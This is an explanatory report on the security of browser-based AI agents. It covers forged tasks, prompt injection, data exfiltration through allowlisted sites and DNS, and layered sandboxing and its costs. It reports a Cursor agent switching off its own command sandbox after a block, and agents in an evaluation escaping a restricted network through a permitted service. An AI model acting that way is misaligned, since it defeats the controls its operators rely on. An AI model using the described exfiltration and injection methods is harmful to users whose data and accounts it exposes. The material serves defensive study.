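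On the kettle errand, an agent with these weaknesses would give an attacker on the forum access to the shop. Site isolation would still keep the two sites in separate renderers, but the attacker could tell the agent to go to the shop and place the order. A container or a virtual machine wouldn't stop the attack because it happens entirely inside the browser. The attack would also be more reliable than prompt injection. When Lee and colleagues tried injected text on the same agents, instructions to visit one address worked in 89 percent of cases on BrowserOS and 52 percent on Nanobrowser. Injected instructions with several steps failed, while forged tasks with several steps succeeded.

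Application rules would still help if they ran outside the renderer. A fixed ban on placing orders, for example, would apply whether the task was forged or came from the user. The extension WebPilot was the only product that resisted the first attack, because its agent only reads and summarises pages and so had no harmful action for an attacker to use. A check based on the user's goal would be less effective. Lee and colleagues built one, using a second model to compare each action with the user's instruction, and it stopped all of the injected text in their tests. But it treats the instruction as trustworthy, so a forged instruction would probably get past it. Chrome's User Alignment Critic could have the same weakness if an attacker managed to forge a task in Chrome.

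Nobody has shown that an attacker can do this. Lee and colleagues left out closed-source browsers because these are much harder to analyse, so their results don't cover Chrome's own agent, Atlas or Comet. The fix is also fairly simple. The background script only has to reject instructions that don't come from the user's panel. It can check this because the browser process labels every message using its own record of which renderer belongs to which site, and an attacker inside a renderer can't change that label. Developers can also block the extension's helper scripts from accessing its storage.

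The makers of BrowserOS dealt with the reported problem, but the other developers hadn't replied when Lee and colleagues finished the paper. BrowserOS then changed its design so that the panel sends instructions to a small server on the user's machine. The researchers found that a hostile web page could send forged instructions directly to that server, so an attacker no longer needed an engine flaw.

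### Errors by those who embed the engine

The mistake was in BrowserOS's new design, not in Chromium, so no Chrome update could correct it. Forever Security, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, published five more examples of this type in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, the company examined the small browsers inside five coding assistants, which agents use to preview web applications or read documentation. *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026), from the German outlet KIberblick, says that the company's report is also advertising but that its technical details are well documented.

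An ordinary browser prevents web pages from running commands on the computer, local files from reading the user's other files, and pages from choosing what appears in the address bar. Each of the five developers relaxed the browser's rules to make the assistant more useful, and in each product one of these three protections failed.

| Product | What an attacker could do | Status on October 29, 2026 |
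|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Run a program on the user's computer, after the user approved a request | Fixed October 1 |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false address above a fake sign-in page | Fixed October 13 |
| Claude Desktop | Read files across the disk from one local page | Not listed among the open flaws |
| VS Code | Read files across the disk from one local page | Open |
| OpenAI Codex | Read files across the disk from one local page | Open |

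The attacks that read files begin when a developer asks the assistant to set up a stranger's project. The assistant offers a link to a page in the project, and the developer clicks it. Codex had no rule confining such a page to its project folder. VS Code and Claude Desktop had one, but it didn't apply to everything the page could start. On Forever's test machine, the page collected login keys and access tokens and sent them out, and the developer saw nothing unusual.

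The companies disagree about whether this counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever's reports because the user has to mark a project as trusted before opening it. Anthropic did accept a report from another firm, Noma Security, that arrived a day after Forever's. OpenAI hadn't answered by publication. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, told Help Net Security that an assistant is unusable in a project without that trust, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". Forever benefits from this view, but the complaint resembles Vardanyan's about permission requests. It is also hard to see how a user could judge a stranger's project before the assistant has helped examine it.

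In Cursor's case, a web page showed the developer a harmless-looking button and hid an instruction for the agent behind it. The agent asked to run the hidden command, and the developer approved it with a single keypress. Cursor's command sandbox blocked it. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, though the page hadn't instructed it to. The attack doesn't work every time, because it depends on what the model does.

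An up-to-date engine wouldn't have prevented any of these five problems, so an operator can't use the number of fixes in Chrome to judge how safe an agent's embedded browser is. Isolation would have helped with the stolen files. If the operating system had let the assistant open only the project folder, the page could not have read login keys elsewhere on the disk, no matter which rule the developer had forgotten. The operator would have to set that limit where the agent can't change it, because Cursor's agent easily turned off a limit it could change.

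## Whether an allowlist bounds where data goes

In Forever Security's test, the stolen login keys were useful to the attacker only because the page could send them out. Many operators rely on an allowlist to prevent that, though people disagree about how much it achieves. The list is supposed to limit both who can influence the agent through text it reads and who can receive its data. Even a list of two sites can expose the agent to many more people than the two companies that run them. The shopping agent's list includes a forum, so anyone with a forum account can write text that the agent will read, and anyone can read what the agent posts there.

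### One name, checked once

In a typical check, the proxy that Anthropic supplies with Claude Code compares the hostname of each new connection from a sandboxed program with the allowed domains, then accepts or refuses the connection. If an allowlist entry doesn't specify a port, the program may use any port on that host. By default the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't inspect what the program sends after the connection is accepted.

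The check therefore covers one domain name at one moment, and doesn't establish who wrote the page, where the site will forward the browser, or what the site's server can do with a request. The leak from Claude Cowork shows why the server's functions matter. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an attacker's Anthropic API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Cowork can't work without access to Anthropic's API. Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but now describes each entry as a "capability grant", since an attacker may use any function that the domain offers.

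### How influence and data get past the list

The most common weakness is that a permitted site carries other people's content. Docker's *Policies*, part of the manual for its agent sandboxes, warns that allowing github.com gives the agent access to everything on that domain, including what users have put there. An entry that covers many hosts is broader still. According to PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist*, a security vendor's guide, any customer of a large cloud provider can register a host under the provider's shared domain, so allowing the whole domain also allows an attacker's host. An example configuration in Vaughan's *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026) has the same weakness, because it allows every host under googleapis.com, where Google's customers can also publish files.

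Redirects got the hostile page into one of the products that Li and Wang tested. They are hard to avoid because many legitimate websites use them, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out. An outside proxy handles redirects better than a check on the *open* tool does, because the browser has to make a new connection to reach the new host.

A page also loads images and other resources without any action by the agent, and their addresses can carry private data, as the page's own address can. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, says its author reported such leaks to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. In May of that year, Microsoft added a header to Bing Chat's pages that generally prevented the browser from loading images. The browser enforced this rule regardless of what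 the model wrote.

Automatic loading can also bring instructions in. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that previews any web address mentioned in a conversation. The preview adds the page's title and description to the model's input, including text that a human visitor would never see. The researchers planted instructions in test pages and asked the agent only for a summary. The agent sent private data to the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, and its final answer looked harmless in 95 percent of the successful attacks. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the model was small and the researchers had placed the secret directly in its input.

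Translating a hostname into the numeric address needed for a connection causes two problems. The first is that a permitted name may point to the operator's own machine. Claude Code's proxy therefore looks up the name after checking the list and refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses. These include the cloud metadata address, which belongs to the kind of service that Li and Wang reached from the screenshot browser. The proxy skips this step when it passes traffic to a company's own proxy, which does the lookup instead. The second problem is that a lookup can carry data out even if no connection follows, which is the reason for NVIDIA's advice on name servers.

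Search boxes and public forms can receive data too. PromptArmor notes that the domain for Google's online documents also hosts Google Forms, so an agent can submit data to a stranger's form without leaving the permitted domain. It can do this by loading an address, without typing anything. OpenAI evidently regards searches as a way for data to leave, because its check for addresses that reveal private information covers both searches and page visits in Deep Research, its research agent, according to *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*.

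Finally, a permitted service may have wider network access than the agent. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents in its July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation left a restricted network through an internal service they were allowed to reach. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes that an agent that can take over an allowlisted destination can also reach whatever that destination can reach. GitLab advises operators to block any functions of such a service that its clients never need, limit its outgoing connections and treat it as if it faced the internet. Operators can do this for services they run themselves, such as an internal search tool, but not for the shop or the forum.

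### Checking in the tool, the browser or a proxy

| Where the check runs | Requests it covers | What it can read | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the tool | The agent's own calls | The full address and the other arguments | Redirects and requests that a page makes by itself |
| In the browser | The browser's requests, while it works as designed | The address, method and contents | Other programs, and code that has taken over the browser |
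| In an outside proxy | Every connection from the isolated programs, if they have no other route | The hostname, and more only with decryption | Misuse of a permitted host |

Developers can extend a check in the tool, but it is often still incomplete. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, intercepts forbidden page loads while the agent's click or keystroke takes effect and for a limited time afterwards. It would miss a forbidden load if the page waited longer to start it. A rule in the browser can also cover later requests, and can distinguish viewing a product page from placing an order.

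A proxy controls the browser's traffic only if the browser can't bypass it. Playwright can send traffic through a proxy and exempt chosen domains, but code that has taken over the browser could ignore both settings. The operating system has to block every route except the proxy, as Claude Code's sandbox does on Linux by running commands in a network namespace with no connection to the outside.

Encryption hides a request's path, method and contents from the proxy. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an optional rule for the company's coding agent, Codex, that permits only the methods normally used to retrieve information. Only a component that can read the requests can enforce that rule. Anthropic also warns of *domain fronting*, in which the hostname that the proxy checks can differ from the site that eventually receives the request.

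Decryption allows more precise rules. After the Cowork leak, Anthropic added a proxy that decrypts traffic to its programming interface and accepts only requests with the virtual machine's own session token. It had to put this check on the user's side because its servers couldn't distinguish an attacker's key from any other customer's. In an experimental Claude Code setting, sandboxed programs receive a placeholder instead of a password, and the proxy inserts the real password only in requests to approved hosts, so a program that leaks the placeholder doesn't reveal the password. However, the proxy can read everything it decrypts, which for the kettle errand would include the user's shop session.

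Operators also have to find out which of an agent's tools an allowlist covers. Claude Code's strict allowlist applies to sandboxed commands, while the tool that fetches web pages for the model follows separate permission rules. If the user permits that tool to read a site, the sandbox also lets commands connect to the site, but the reverse is not true. A user who meant only to let the agent read some documentation has therefore also let every sandboxed program send data to that site.

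### Trail of Bits' tests

The security firm Trail of Bits attacked several browsers with built-in agents. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026) divides such a browser's surroundings into four *trust zones*. The first is the chat, including the agent's conversation and stored state. The second is other companies' servers, chiefly those that run the model. The third is the websites that hold the user's private data, each of which counts as its own zone. The fourth is the rest of the internet, including attackers' sites.

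Trail of Bits then names four ways in which data can cross between zones when it shouldn't.

| Violation | What happens | On the kettle errand |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Untrusted text enters the chat | The agent reads a stranger's forum post |
| Context in | Private data from a website enters the chat | The agent reads the home address in the shop account |
| Reverse context in | Data from the chat changes the user's state on a website or in the browser | The agent signs the user in to a stranger's shop account |
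| Context out | Data from the chat goes into an outside request | The agent puts the home address into a forum post |

Almost any task involves some of these, and they become dangerous in combination. Injection alone caused agents to repeat false information. With reverse context in, a hostile page silently signed the user in to an account the attacker controlled, where the user might enter private information. Injection and context out together leaked the conversation, and when context in was added, the leak extended to websites where the user was logged in.

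Restricting destinations didn't prevent these leaks. In one test, the researchers leaked data through DNS lookups of nonexistent hosts under a permitted domain, which works if an attacker can observe unencrypted lookups. In another, they used Google Search in a way that would let an attacker read the leaked data afterwards. They also sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram user. When the user asked for a summary, the agent leaked contact names or pieces of other messages. An agent that could operate the page could send these through Instagram's own chat, so an allowlist containing only Instagram wouldn't have stopped the leak.

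Trail of Bits doesn't name the products, because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure. It also doesn't report how many browsers it tested, how often the attacks failed or which restrictions each product had, so the tests show that these leaks are possible but not how common they are. Trail of Bits says the flaws affect agentic browsers broadly, but in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven such browsers and found large differences in how much each agent could do with web content. In the least restrictive ones, a hostile website that managed to inject instructions could use the agent to steal content from other origins.

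### A same-origin rule for the agent

Trail of Bits proposes limiting the agent's requests based on what it has already read. The browser keeps a list of the origins whose content has entered the chat, and counts each attached file as a separate origin. While the list is empty, the agent may make requests to any origin. Once the list contains one origin, the agent may make requests only to that origin. With two or more, it may not make any requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

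On the kettle errand, the agent can open the forum because it hasn't read anything yet. After that it can read more threads and name the recommended kettle, but it can't open the shop. If it starts in the shop, it can search for kettles and fill the basket, but it can't check the forum for which one to buy. The rule therefore prevents the agent from completing the errand in one session. The user would have to run a session for each site and copy the kettle's name from one to the other, much as in Vardanyan's scheme of separate agents.

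In return, the rule prevents two of the failures in the original example. A forum post can't cause an order, since an agent that has read the post can't contact the shop. The agent also can't copy the home address from the shop to the forum. But a hostile review on the shop's own pages could still get the agent to place an order, because the review and the order share an origin. The leak through Instagram's own chat would also remain possible.

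The rule as Trail of Bits describes it has another gap, because the list records pages and files but not what the user has typed. If the user mentions their address in the chat and the agent then opens an attacker's site, that site is the only origin on the list, so the rule allows the agent to send the address there. An ordinary allowlist would prevent this by stopping the agent from opening the attacker's site.

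Many useful tasks would fail under the rule. An agent couldn't compare prices in two shops, or read a flight's date in a webmail account and enter it in another company's calendar. Because origins are narrower than sites, the rule could stop the agent even within one shop, if the checkout is on a separate subdomain. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that a user who asks for a summary may expect it to include frames embedded from other origins, such as advertisements. If the browser counted such a frame, one page would block all further requests. Web search would be affected most. Trail of Bits would treat it as a tool that brings in several origins and allow it only in an empty chat. Read strictly, this means the agent could report the search results but not open any of them.

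Trail of Bits calls the approach flexible and efficient when well designed, but doesn't report building it or measuring how many tasks it would block. The rule suits an assistant that works on one page or one site at a time. It is too strict for general errands, and asking the user to approve each exception would mean frequent prompts.

A finer rule would track individual pieces of data. Trail of Bits describes CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, in which one model plans the task from the user's request alone and another, without tools, processes untrusted content. The system labels each piece of data with its source and permitted recipients. Before a tool runs, it checks those labels against policies that someone still has to write. The kettle's name could then pass from the forum to the shop, while the home address could go only to the shop.

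OpenAI takes a simpler approach in ChatGPT by checking whole addresses instead of domains. A separate crawler with no access to users' conversations collects public addresses, and the agent may load these automatically. For any other address, OpenAI's software tells the agent to try a different site or asks the user first. Chrome applies a similar rule to addresses its model writes. An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, although the choice between two public pages can still reveal a little. The check doesn't prevent a page from influencing the agent, and OpenAI doesn't claim that it does.

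### What defenders of allowlists reply

People who defend allowlists accept most of these gaps but argue that a short list still blocks nearly every destination an attacker might use, whether or not the model has been fooled. GitHub's *Security Architecture*, which describes a firewall for agents in automated software pipelines, assumes that an agent may try to send data to the wrong place and aims to make the attempt fail while legitimate work continues. By design, the firewall controls only which domains the agent can contact.

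Lan and colleagues provide some evidence for this reply. They repeated one of their attacks 30 times under each of several defences. The agent leaked data in every run without a defence, and in two-thirds of runs when its instructions told it never to obey web content. Marking the web content as untrusted made no difference. An allowlist of four domains blocked every attempt. But they had chosen an attacker's domain plainly outside the list, so the test didn't cover leaks through permitted sites. They expect attackers to use compromised websites and redirects on trusted ones. A filter for suspicious addresses also blocked every attempt, but this is weaker evidence because one of the words it looked for appears in the paper's sample attack.

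A short list also makes the remaining traffic easier to audit. Docker's sandbox records which hosts an agent has contacted and which requests the proxy refused. In the kettle errand, any third host in that record would be a reason to investigate. GitLab says that services that only deliver software packages normally have such uniform traffic that a bulk upload or a long-lasting connection stands out.

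The record is less useful for permitted hosts. It would show that the agent contacted the forum, but not that it posted the home address there. Anthropic describes the same problem with hijacked tools, where the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Some hosts also can't be removed from the allowlist. The firewall for GitHub's Copilot coding agent always allows the hosts that the agent uses to work with GitHub, just as Cowork always needs Anthropic's interface.

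The reply is therefore strongest for an agent with a narrow job on sites where strangers can neither post content nor read what the agent posts. General browsing is where it is weakest, because overly strict lists can lead to frequent warnings, according to OpenAI. If the user chose the kettle and took the forum off the list, the agent could send the home address only to the shop, which already has it. The agent could still expose the address by publishing it in one of the shop's customer reviews.

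## What the layers stop when combined

An operator who can't rely on an allowlist alone must add other layers, and people disagree about which should come first. Each layer makes the agent slower, more expensive or less convenient to use, and helps with only some of the failures that could spoil the kettle errand.

The table adds one layer at a time, from left to right. The tool limits are the agent's three tools, the two-site allowlist and an application rule that blocks clicks on buttons labelled as purchases. The limited account is a second shop account with no saved card, address or past orders.

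| Failure | Tool limits alone | Plus the browser's own sandbox | Plus a container with egress control | Plus a virtual machine | Plus a limited shop account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A page takes over the browser | Not stopped | Held in the renderer, unless the attacker has a sandbox escape | Files hidden and connections limited, unless the kernel has a usable flaw | Host protected, unless the hypervisor has a usable flaw | Host no safer, but less to steal from the shop |
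| The agent places an unwanted order | Stopped if the rule recognises the click | No change | No change | No change | Stopped at payment |
| Private data leaves through an allowed site | Not stopped | No change | No change | No change | No address in the account to leak |

Tool limits do little against a renderer takeover. With the allowlist, the browser opens fewer pages, but the forum is on the list, and code that controls a renderer doesn't make tool calls that the application could refuse. The browser's own sandbox keeps that code away from the user's files but doesn't stop it from sending forged tasks to a badly designed agent, as Lee and colleagues did with BrowserOS.

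Once an attacker's code has escaped the browser's sandbox, the container keeps it from seeing the user's documents. Egress control limits the code to permitted hosts, but it can still post what it finds on the forum. A flaw in the kernel that the container shares with the host can let the code out. In a virtual machine, the same flaw gives the attacker only the virtual machine's kernel. The limited account doesn't protect the computer, but it contains no card or address for the attacker to steal if the code reaches the shop session.

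The purchase rule prevents an unwanted order if the agent clicks a clearly labelled button, but not if the agent places the order with a key press or an unlabelled button. The browser's own sandbox doesn't help, because a page from the shop is supposed to send requests to the shop. Egress control permits the connection for the same reason, and a virtual machine passes it along. An account without a card stops the order at checkout, unless the shop lets customers pay on delivery.

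The tool limits don't prevent the leak of the home address because they allow the agent to read the shop's pages and type on the forum. The browser's sandbox separates the two sites' scripts, but the agent reads both sites. Egress control blocks only unlisted hosts, and the forum is listed. A virtual machine protects files on the host, but the address is in the shop account. The limited account keeps the address from the agent unless the user types it into the request.

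### The chance of damage to the host

An attacker who wants to damage the host from a web page has to compromise the browser engine, escape from the browser's own sandbox and then escape from the container. The chance of all this happening is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(host damage) = P(engine compromise) × P(sandbox escape, given engine compromise) × P(container escape, given both)

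Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engine has a 2 percent chance of being compromised in a year. An attacker who compromises it then has a 10 percent chance of escaping the sandbox and, after that, a 20 percent chance of escaping the container. If the container runs inside a virtual machine, the attacker must also get past the hypervisor, which has a 5 percent chance of succeeding.

| Layers in place | Calculation | Chance in a year |
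|---|---|---|
| Container, with the browser's sandbox off | 2% × 20% | 0.4%, or 1 in 250 |
| Browser's sandbox and container | 2% × 10% × 20% | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500 |
| Both, inside a virtual machine | 2% × 10% × 20% × 5% | 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000 |

Some security specialists object to calculations like this because attacks are deliberate, not random. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that a system's owner still doesn't know when the next successful attack will come, and that a probability can express this uncertainty. They don't expect the numbers to be accurate, but the calculation can still show that one design is better than another over a wide range of values.

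Littlewood and Strigini also warn against multiplying failure rates as if the layers failed independently, a claim they say is rarely, if ever, correct. Two versions of a program that each fail once in a thousand uses fail together once in a million only if their failures are unrelated. In experiments, pairs of programs often failed on the same inputs. The pairs were still much more reliable on average than single programs, so adding a second program helped, but less than multiplying the failure rates would predict.

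A browser's sandbox and a container can fail together because both rely on the host's kernel. Google Project Zero's *from chrome renderer code exec to kernel* (2025) describes a flaw in an obscure feature of the Linux kernel. Chrome never used the feature, but its sandbox let renderers reach it. The researcher who found the flaw wrote an attack that went from code running in a renderer to control of the kernel without first taking over the browser process. Linux's developers fixed the flaw, and Chrome now blocks the feature in renderers.

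Google Project Zero tested this attack on an ordinary Debian desktop. In a container, an attacker who controlled the kernel would have passed both layers at once, because containers share the host's kernel. The container's system-call filter would have helped only if it blocked something the attack needed.

To include such a flaw in the example, suppose that 3 percent of attackers who control a renderer can take over the kernel directly. The other 97 percent still need two separate escapes, which both succeed 2 percent of the time (10% × 20%). The chance of host damage after an engine compromise is then 3% + 97% × 2%, or 4.94 percent. Since the chance of an engine compromise is 2 percent a year, the yearly chance of host damage is about 0.1 percent, or 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 2,500.

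The original formula is still correct, but the chance of a container escape, given the earlier steps, has risen from 20 to 39 percent because some attackers who get past the browser's sandbox now do so with a kernel flaw that also gets them past the container. An operator who took the 20 percent from a test of the container alone would underestimate the risk.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. That favours a virtual machine over a second mechanism that depends on the same kernel. With the invented 5 percent chance of getting past the hypervisor, the risk in the example falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents, makes the same structural argument but adds that security also depends on how well each product is built.

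These probabilities can also change suddenly. In April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in Linux kernels going back to 2017 that lets an ordinary user gain full administrative rights. According to *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), a notice from the vulnerability-disclosure centre CERT/CC, attackers may be able to use it to escape from containers. Running the container inside a virtual machine confines the damage to that virtual machine.

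Attack code for Copy Fail became public before many Linux distributions had a fix, so Docker released a version of its container software that blocked access to the flawed feature. Until an operator installed either the Linux fix or the Docker update, the container may have added very little protection. This was most dangerous for a browser running with its own sandbox off, because an attacker who exploited a flaw in the browser engine could try Copy Fail next.

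### The chance of an unwanted order

An unwanted order depends on different events:

P(unwanted order) = P(agent attempts it) × P(policy permits it, given the attempt) × P(shop accepts it, given both)

The isolation layers don't affect the chance of an unwanted order, because the agent doesn't have to escape from anything to place one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent has a 20 percent chance of attempting an unwanted order in a year, that the application's rule misses 30 percent of attempts, and that the shop accepts 95 percent of the orders it receives. The chance of an unwanted order is then 20% × 30% × 95%, or 5.7 percent, whether or not the operator runs the browser in a container or virtual machine.

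Changing the policy or the account does lower the chance. If the developer replaces the button rule with a check on the order request itself, and the check misses 2 percent of attempts, the chance falls to 0.38 percent. If the developer keeps the button rule but the user switches to an account without a card, and the shop then accepts 2 percent of orders, the chance falls to 0.12 percent.

A hostile page that takes over the browser can also place an order. In the example, the chance of an engine compromise followed by a sandbox escape is 0.2 percent, and the shop would accept nearly all of the resulting orders. That is small compared with 5.7 percent, but it is about half of the 0.38 percent that remains under the stricter policy. Code that controls the browser can bypass that policy. The browser's own sandbox reduces this risk by protecting the shop session from other pages, but a container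 or virtual machine around the whole browser does not. Using a shop account without a card protects against unwanted orders from both the agent and the attacker.

Likewise, the chance that the address leaks is the chance that the agent has it and tries to post it, the policy permits the post, and the forum accepts it.

### The conflict between the browser's sandbox and the container

Adding a container can leave an operator without the browser's own sandbox. According to Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox*, the browser places each renderer in new namespaces, with no direct network access and an empty, read-only directory, and also filters its system calls. The filter can't simply replace the namespaces because, as Chromium explains elsewhere, restricting network access with a filter alone is hard.

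Docker blocks the creation of new namespaces by default. Its standard filter disables about 44 of more than 300 system calls, and Docker advises against changing it. This caution is reasonable because a program has administrative powers inside a *user namespace* it creates, which lets ordinary programs reach parts of the kernel normally reserved for administrators. Ubuntu cites a Google report in which 44 percent of the exploits needed the ability to create user namespaces. A program in a container can also use this ability to attack the host.

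Chromium therefore won't start normally in a default Docker container, and the available instructions for running it differ. Playwright's *Docker* (release 1.49.1) says that the library's ready-made image runs the browser as root, which turns off Chromium's sandbox. For untrusted sites, it recommends a separate user account and a filter that also permits the three system calls that create and join namespaces. But it also recommends not using the image for untrusted sites at all.

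Puppeteer's *Troubleshooting* (version 24.6.1) strongly discourages running without the sandbox. But its Docker example gives the container SYS_ADMIN, a broad administrative privilege, and its instructions for GitLab's build system and the hosting service Heroku tell users to turn the sandbox off. Li and Wang advise fixing the container's configuration with either a suitable filter or SYS_ADMIN, but these are very different changes. Docker lists mounting file systems and loading programs into the kernel among the operations that SYS_ADMIN controls, so granting it allows much more than Chromium needs.

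Operators may not know that the sandbox is off. In *Start browser with sandbox enabled*, a discussion on GitHub, a user of a container image for Chrome couldn't work out how to turn on the sandbox. A maintainer answered that the image always turned the sandbox off because the image didn't come with a suitable filter. The project may have changed this since.

| Choice | Browser's own sandbox | Barrier around the browser |
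|---|---|---|
| Turn Chromium's sandbox off | Lost | The default container, now the only barrier |
| Give the container SYS_ADMIN | Works | A much weaker container |
| Permit only the calls for namespaces | Works | A somewhat weaker container |
| Permit those calls, inside a virtual machine | Works | The weaker container, then the hypervisor |
| Run the container on gVisor | Works, according to METR | A substitute kernel |
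| Run the browser in its own virtual machine, without a container | Works if that machine's kernel supports it | The hypervisor |

With the browser's sandbox off, an attacker who has compromised the engine only has to escape the ordinary container to damage the host, which has a 20 percent chance of success in the example. With the sandbox on and a container that stops no one, the attacker still has to escape the sandbox, which has a 10 percent chance. Turning the sandbox off is therefore worse than keeping it on in a useless container whenever the sandbox is harder to escape than the ordinary container. The high price of Chrome sandbox escapes suggests that it usually is, although a kernel flaw that defeats both would narrow the difference.

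The calculation also omits the risk to logged-in sessions. Without the browser's sandbox, a flaw in the browser engine exposes every session in the browser, even if the attacker never escapes the container. For an operator who needs a container, the safest options in the table are running it on gVisor or running it inside a virtual machine with the system calls for namespaces permitted. Someone who only needs to isolate one browser can use a virtual machine without a container.

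Ubuntu creates a similar conflict without a container, because it restricts user namespaces for ordinary programs but makes an exception for Chrome in its usual location. A copy of Chrome that Puppeteer downloads isn't in that location, so it may fail to start. According to the Chromium project, the easiest workaround for developers is to turn off Ubuntu's restriction for the whole machine. Making an exception for one folder is slightly safer. Using an older helper program that sets up the sandbox without user namespaces is the safest, although the resulting sandbox may be slightly weaker. The project also says nobody should browse the open web with the sandbox off.

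Ubuntu's restriction is only a partial defence. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* describes it as a way to reduce what attackers can reach in the kernel, not to stop kernel exploits directly. Qualys' *three bypasses of Ubuntu unprivileged user namespace restrictions* reports that an ordinary program could get around it, in one case through an exception meant for programs such as Chrome.

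### What SEChrome adds and costs

Operators can also put another filter around the browser. SEChrome, from Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, checks the browser's system calls and blocks file access, new programs and network requests that its policy doesn't permit. It can do this with seccomp, the kernel's own filter, or with *ptrace*, a Linux feature that lets one process watch and control another. Li and Wang measured how much each method slowed down Chrome 143 on three standard benchmarks.

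| Benchmark | What it tests | Overhead with seccomp | Overhead with ptrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedometer | General performance | 0.69% | 33.10% |
| MotionMark | Graphics | 0.05% | 23.72% |
| JetStream | Scripts | 1.82% | 11.31% |

Ptrace is much slower than seccomp because it has to switch to the watching process and back for each call it checks. ImperialViolet's *Sandboxing on Linux* (2008) timed one simple system call at 128 nanoseconds normally and 13,800 under ptrace, about a hundred times as long. A browser's overall slowdown is much smaller because it also does a lot of work between system calls. Li and Wang's text puts the slowdown at under 1 percent for seccomp and about 20 percent for ptrace, but their table goes as high as 1.82 and 33.10 percent, respectively.

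SEChrome's seccomp mode is faster than its ptrace mode, but in a container it needs SYS_ADMIN, the same broad privilege that weakens the container. Some managed cloud services don't allow that privilege. The ptrace mode needs no special privilege, so operators of restricted containers may have to use it. Li and Wang consider it adequate for light and medium loads.

Li and Wang also tested SEChrome against known flaws in older versions of Chrome and report that it blocked every attack. They list five of the flaws, dating from 2021 to 2024. Four would let an attacker run commands, and one would let an attacker read files. In four of the five tests, the attack ran but SEChrome limited it to the harmless commands or files on its list. In the other, the flaw had no effect because they had started Chrome with the faulty part of its script compiler switched off, so that test shows the value of turning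 off unneeded parts but not of checking system calls.

Li and Wang ran all of these tests on their own program, using flaws they chose. They say SEChrome also blocks zero-day attacks, which is plausible because its policy doesn't depend on which flaw the attacker used. But the five listed flaws were all public. SEChrome also wouldn't stop an unwanted order.

Li and Wang also used their own count to estimate that turning off graphics acceleration and just-in-time compilation would remove nearly 40 percent of Chrome's high-severity flaws. If attackers used flaws in proportion to that count, the example's 2 percent chance of an engine compromise would fall to about 1.2 percent. The real benefit may be smaller, because an attacker who finds the compiler switched off can look for a flaw elsewhere. It could be larger if attackers prefer compiler flaws.

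### Three deployments

The best layer to add first depends on where the browser runs and what it is logged in to.

| Deployment | Dominant residual risk | What to add first, once the browser is up to date and its sandbox is on |
|---|---|---|
| Reader of public pages, logged out | A page takes over the browser and reaches the machine | A disposable virtual machine |
| Agent in the user's logged-in browser | The agent misuses an account it may use | Limits on accounts and on particular requests |
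| Shared browser on a company's server | A takeover spreads to other users or the internal network | A separate virtual machine for each task, cut off from the internal network |

**An agent that only reads public pages** has no account it could use to buy things and little private data to leak. But it may open many unfamiliar sites, which gives attackers more chances to exploit a flaw in the browser engine. If it runs on the user's own computer, the user's files are the most valuable thing an attacker could reach.

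A virtual machine adds little burden here, since the user doesn't have to log in to anything inside it. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system that gives each agent job its own virtual machine, uses Firecracker, which can start a small virtual machine in a few hundred milliseconds. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor, another option, added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection in one healthcare deployment, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files in sequence was 20 to 40 percent slower, but the agents rarely had to wait for files.

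*Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs can be excessive for code that runs for 50 milliseconds. A browsing task usually lasts much longer, so this objection is weaker for browser agents. Once the reader runs in a disposable machine with no secrets and no access to private networks, an attacker who takes it over gains little. The main remaining risk is that a page misleads the agent into giving a wrong answer, which isolation cannot prevent.

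**An agent in a user's logged-in browser** can use every account the user has open, even though a current desktop Chrome already has its sandbox on and updates itself. Moving the browser to a virtual machine would protect the user's files, but the agent would have the same access to the accounts once the user logged in again there.

For an agent in a logged-in browser, misuse of the user's accounts is the dominant risk. The browser usually gives access to email and perhaps a bank, where one mistaken message or payment could do as much damage as a takeover, and such a mistake is more likely. If the agent could only buy kettles, a takeover would matter more despite being less likely. In the invented example, a 5.7 percent chance of losing $40 on a kettle costs the user about $2.30 a year on average, while a 0.2 percent chance of a takeover that does $5,000 of damage costs $10.

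The user should therefore start with separate accounts that hold less, and with fixed rules for requests that spend money, send messages or delete things. These limits reduce convenience more than they add computing time. The user has to maintain a second account and answer some questions, and the agent will fail at some errands it could otherwise finish.

**A shared server-side browser** makes a takeover more harmful because the attacker may also reach other users' tasks and the company's internal network. Li and Wang describe pools of browsers that run for a long time in the same containers, so an attacker can tamper with tasks that haven't started yet.

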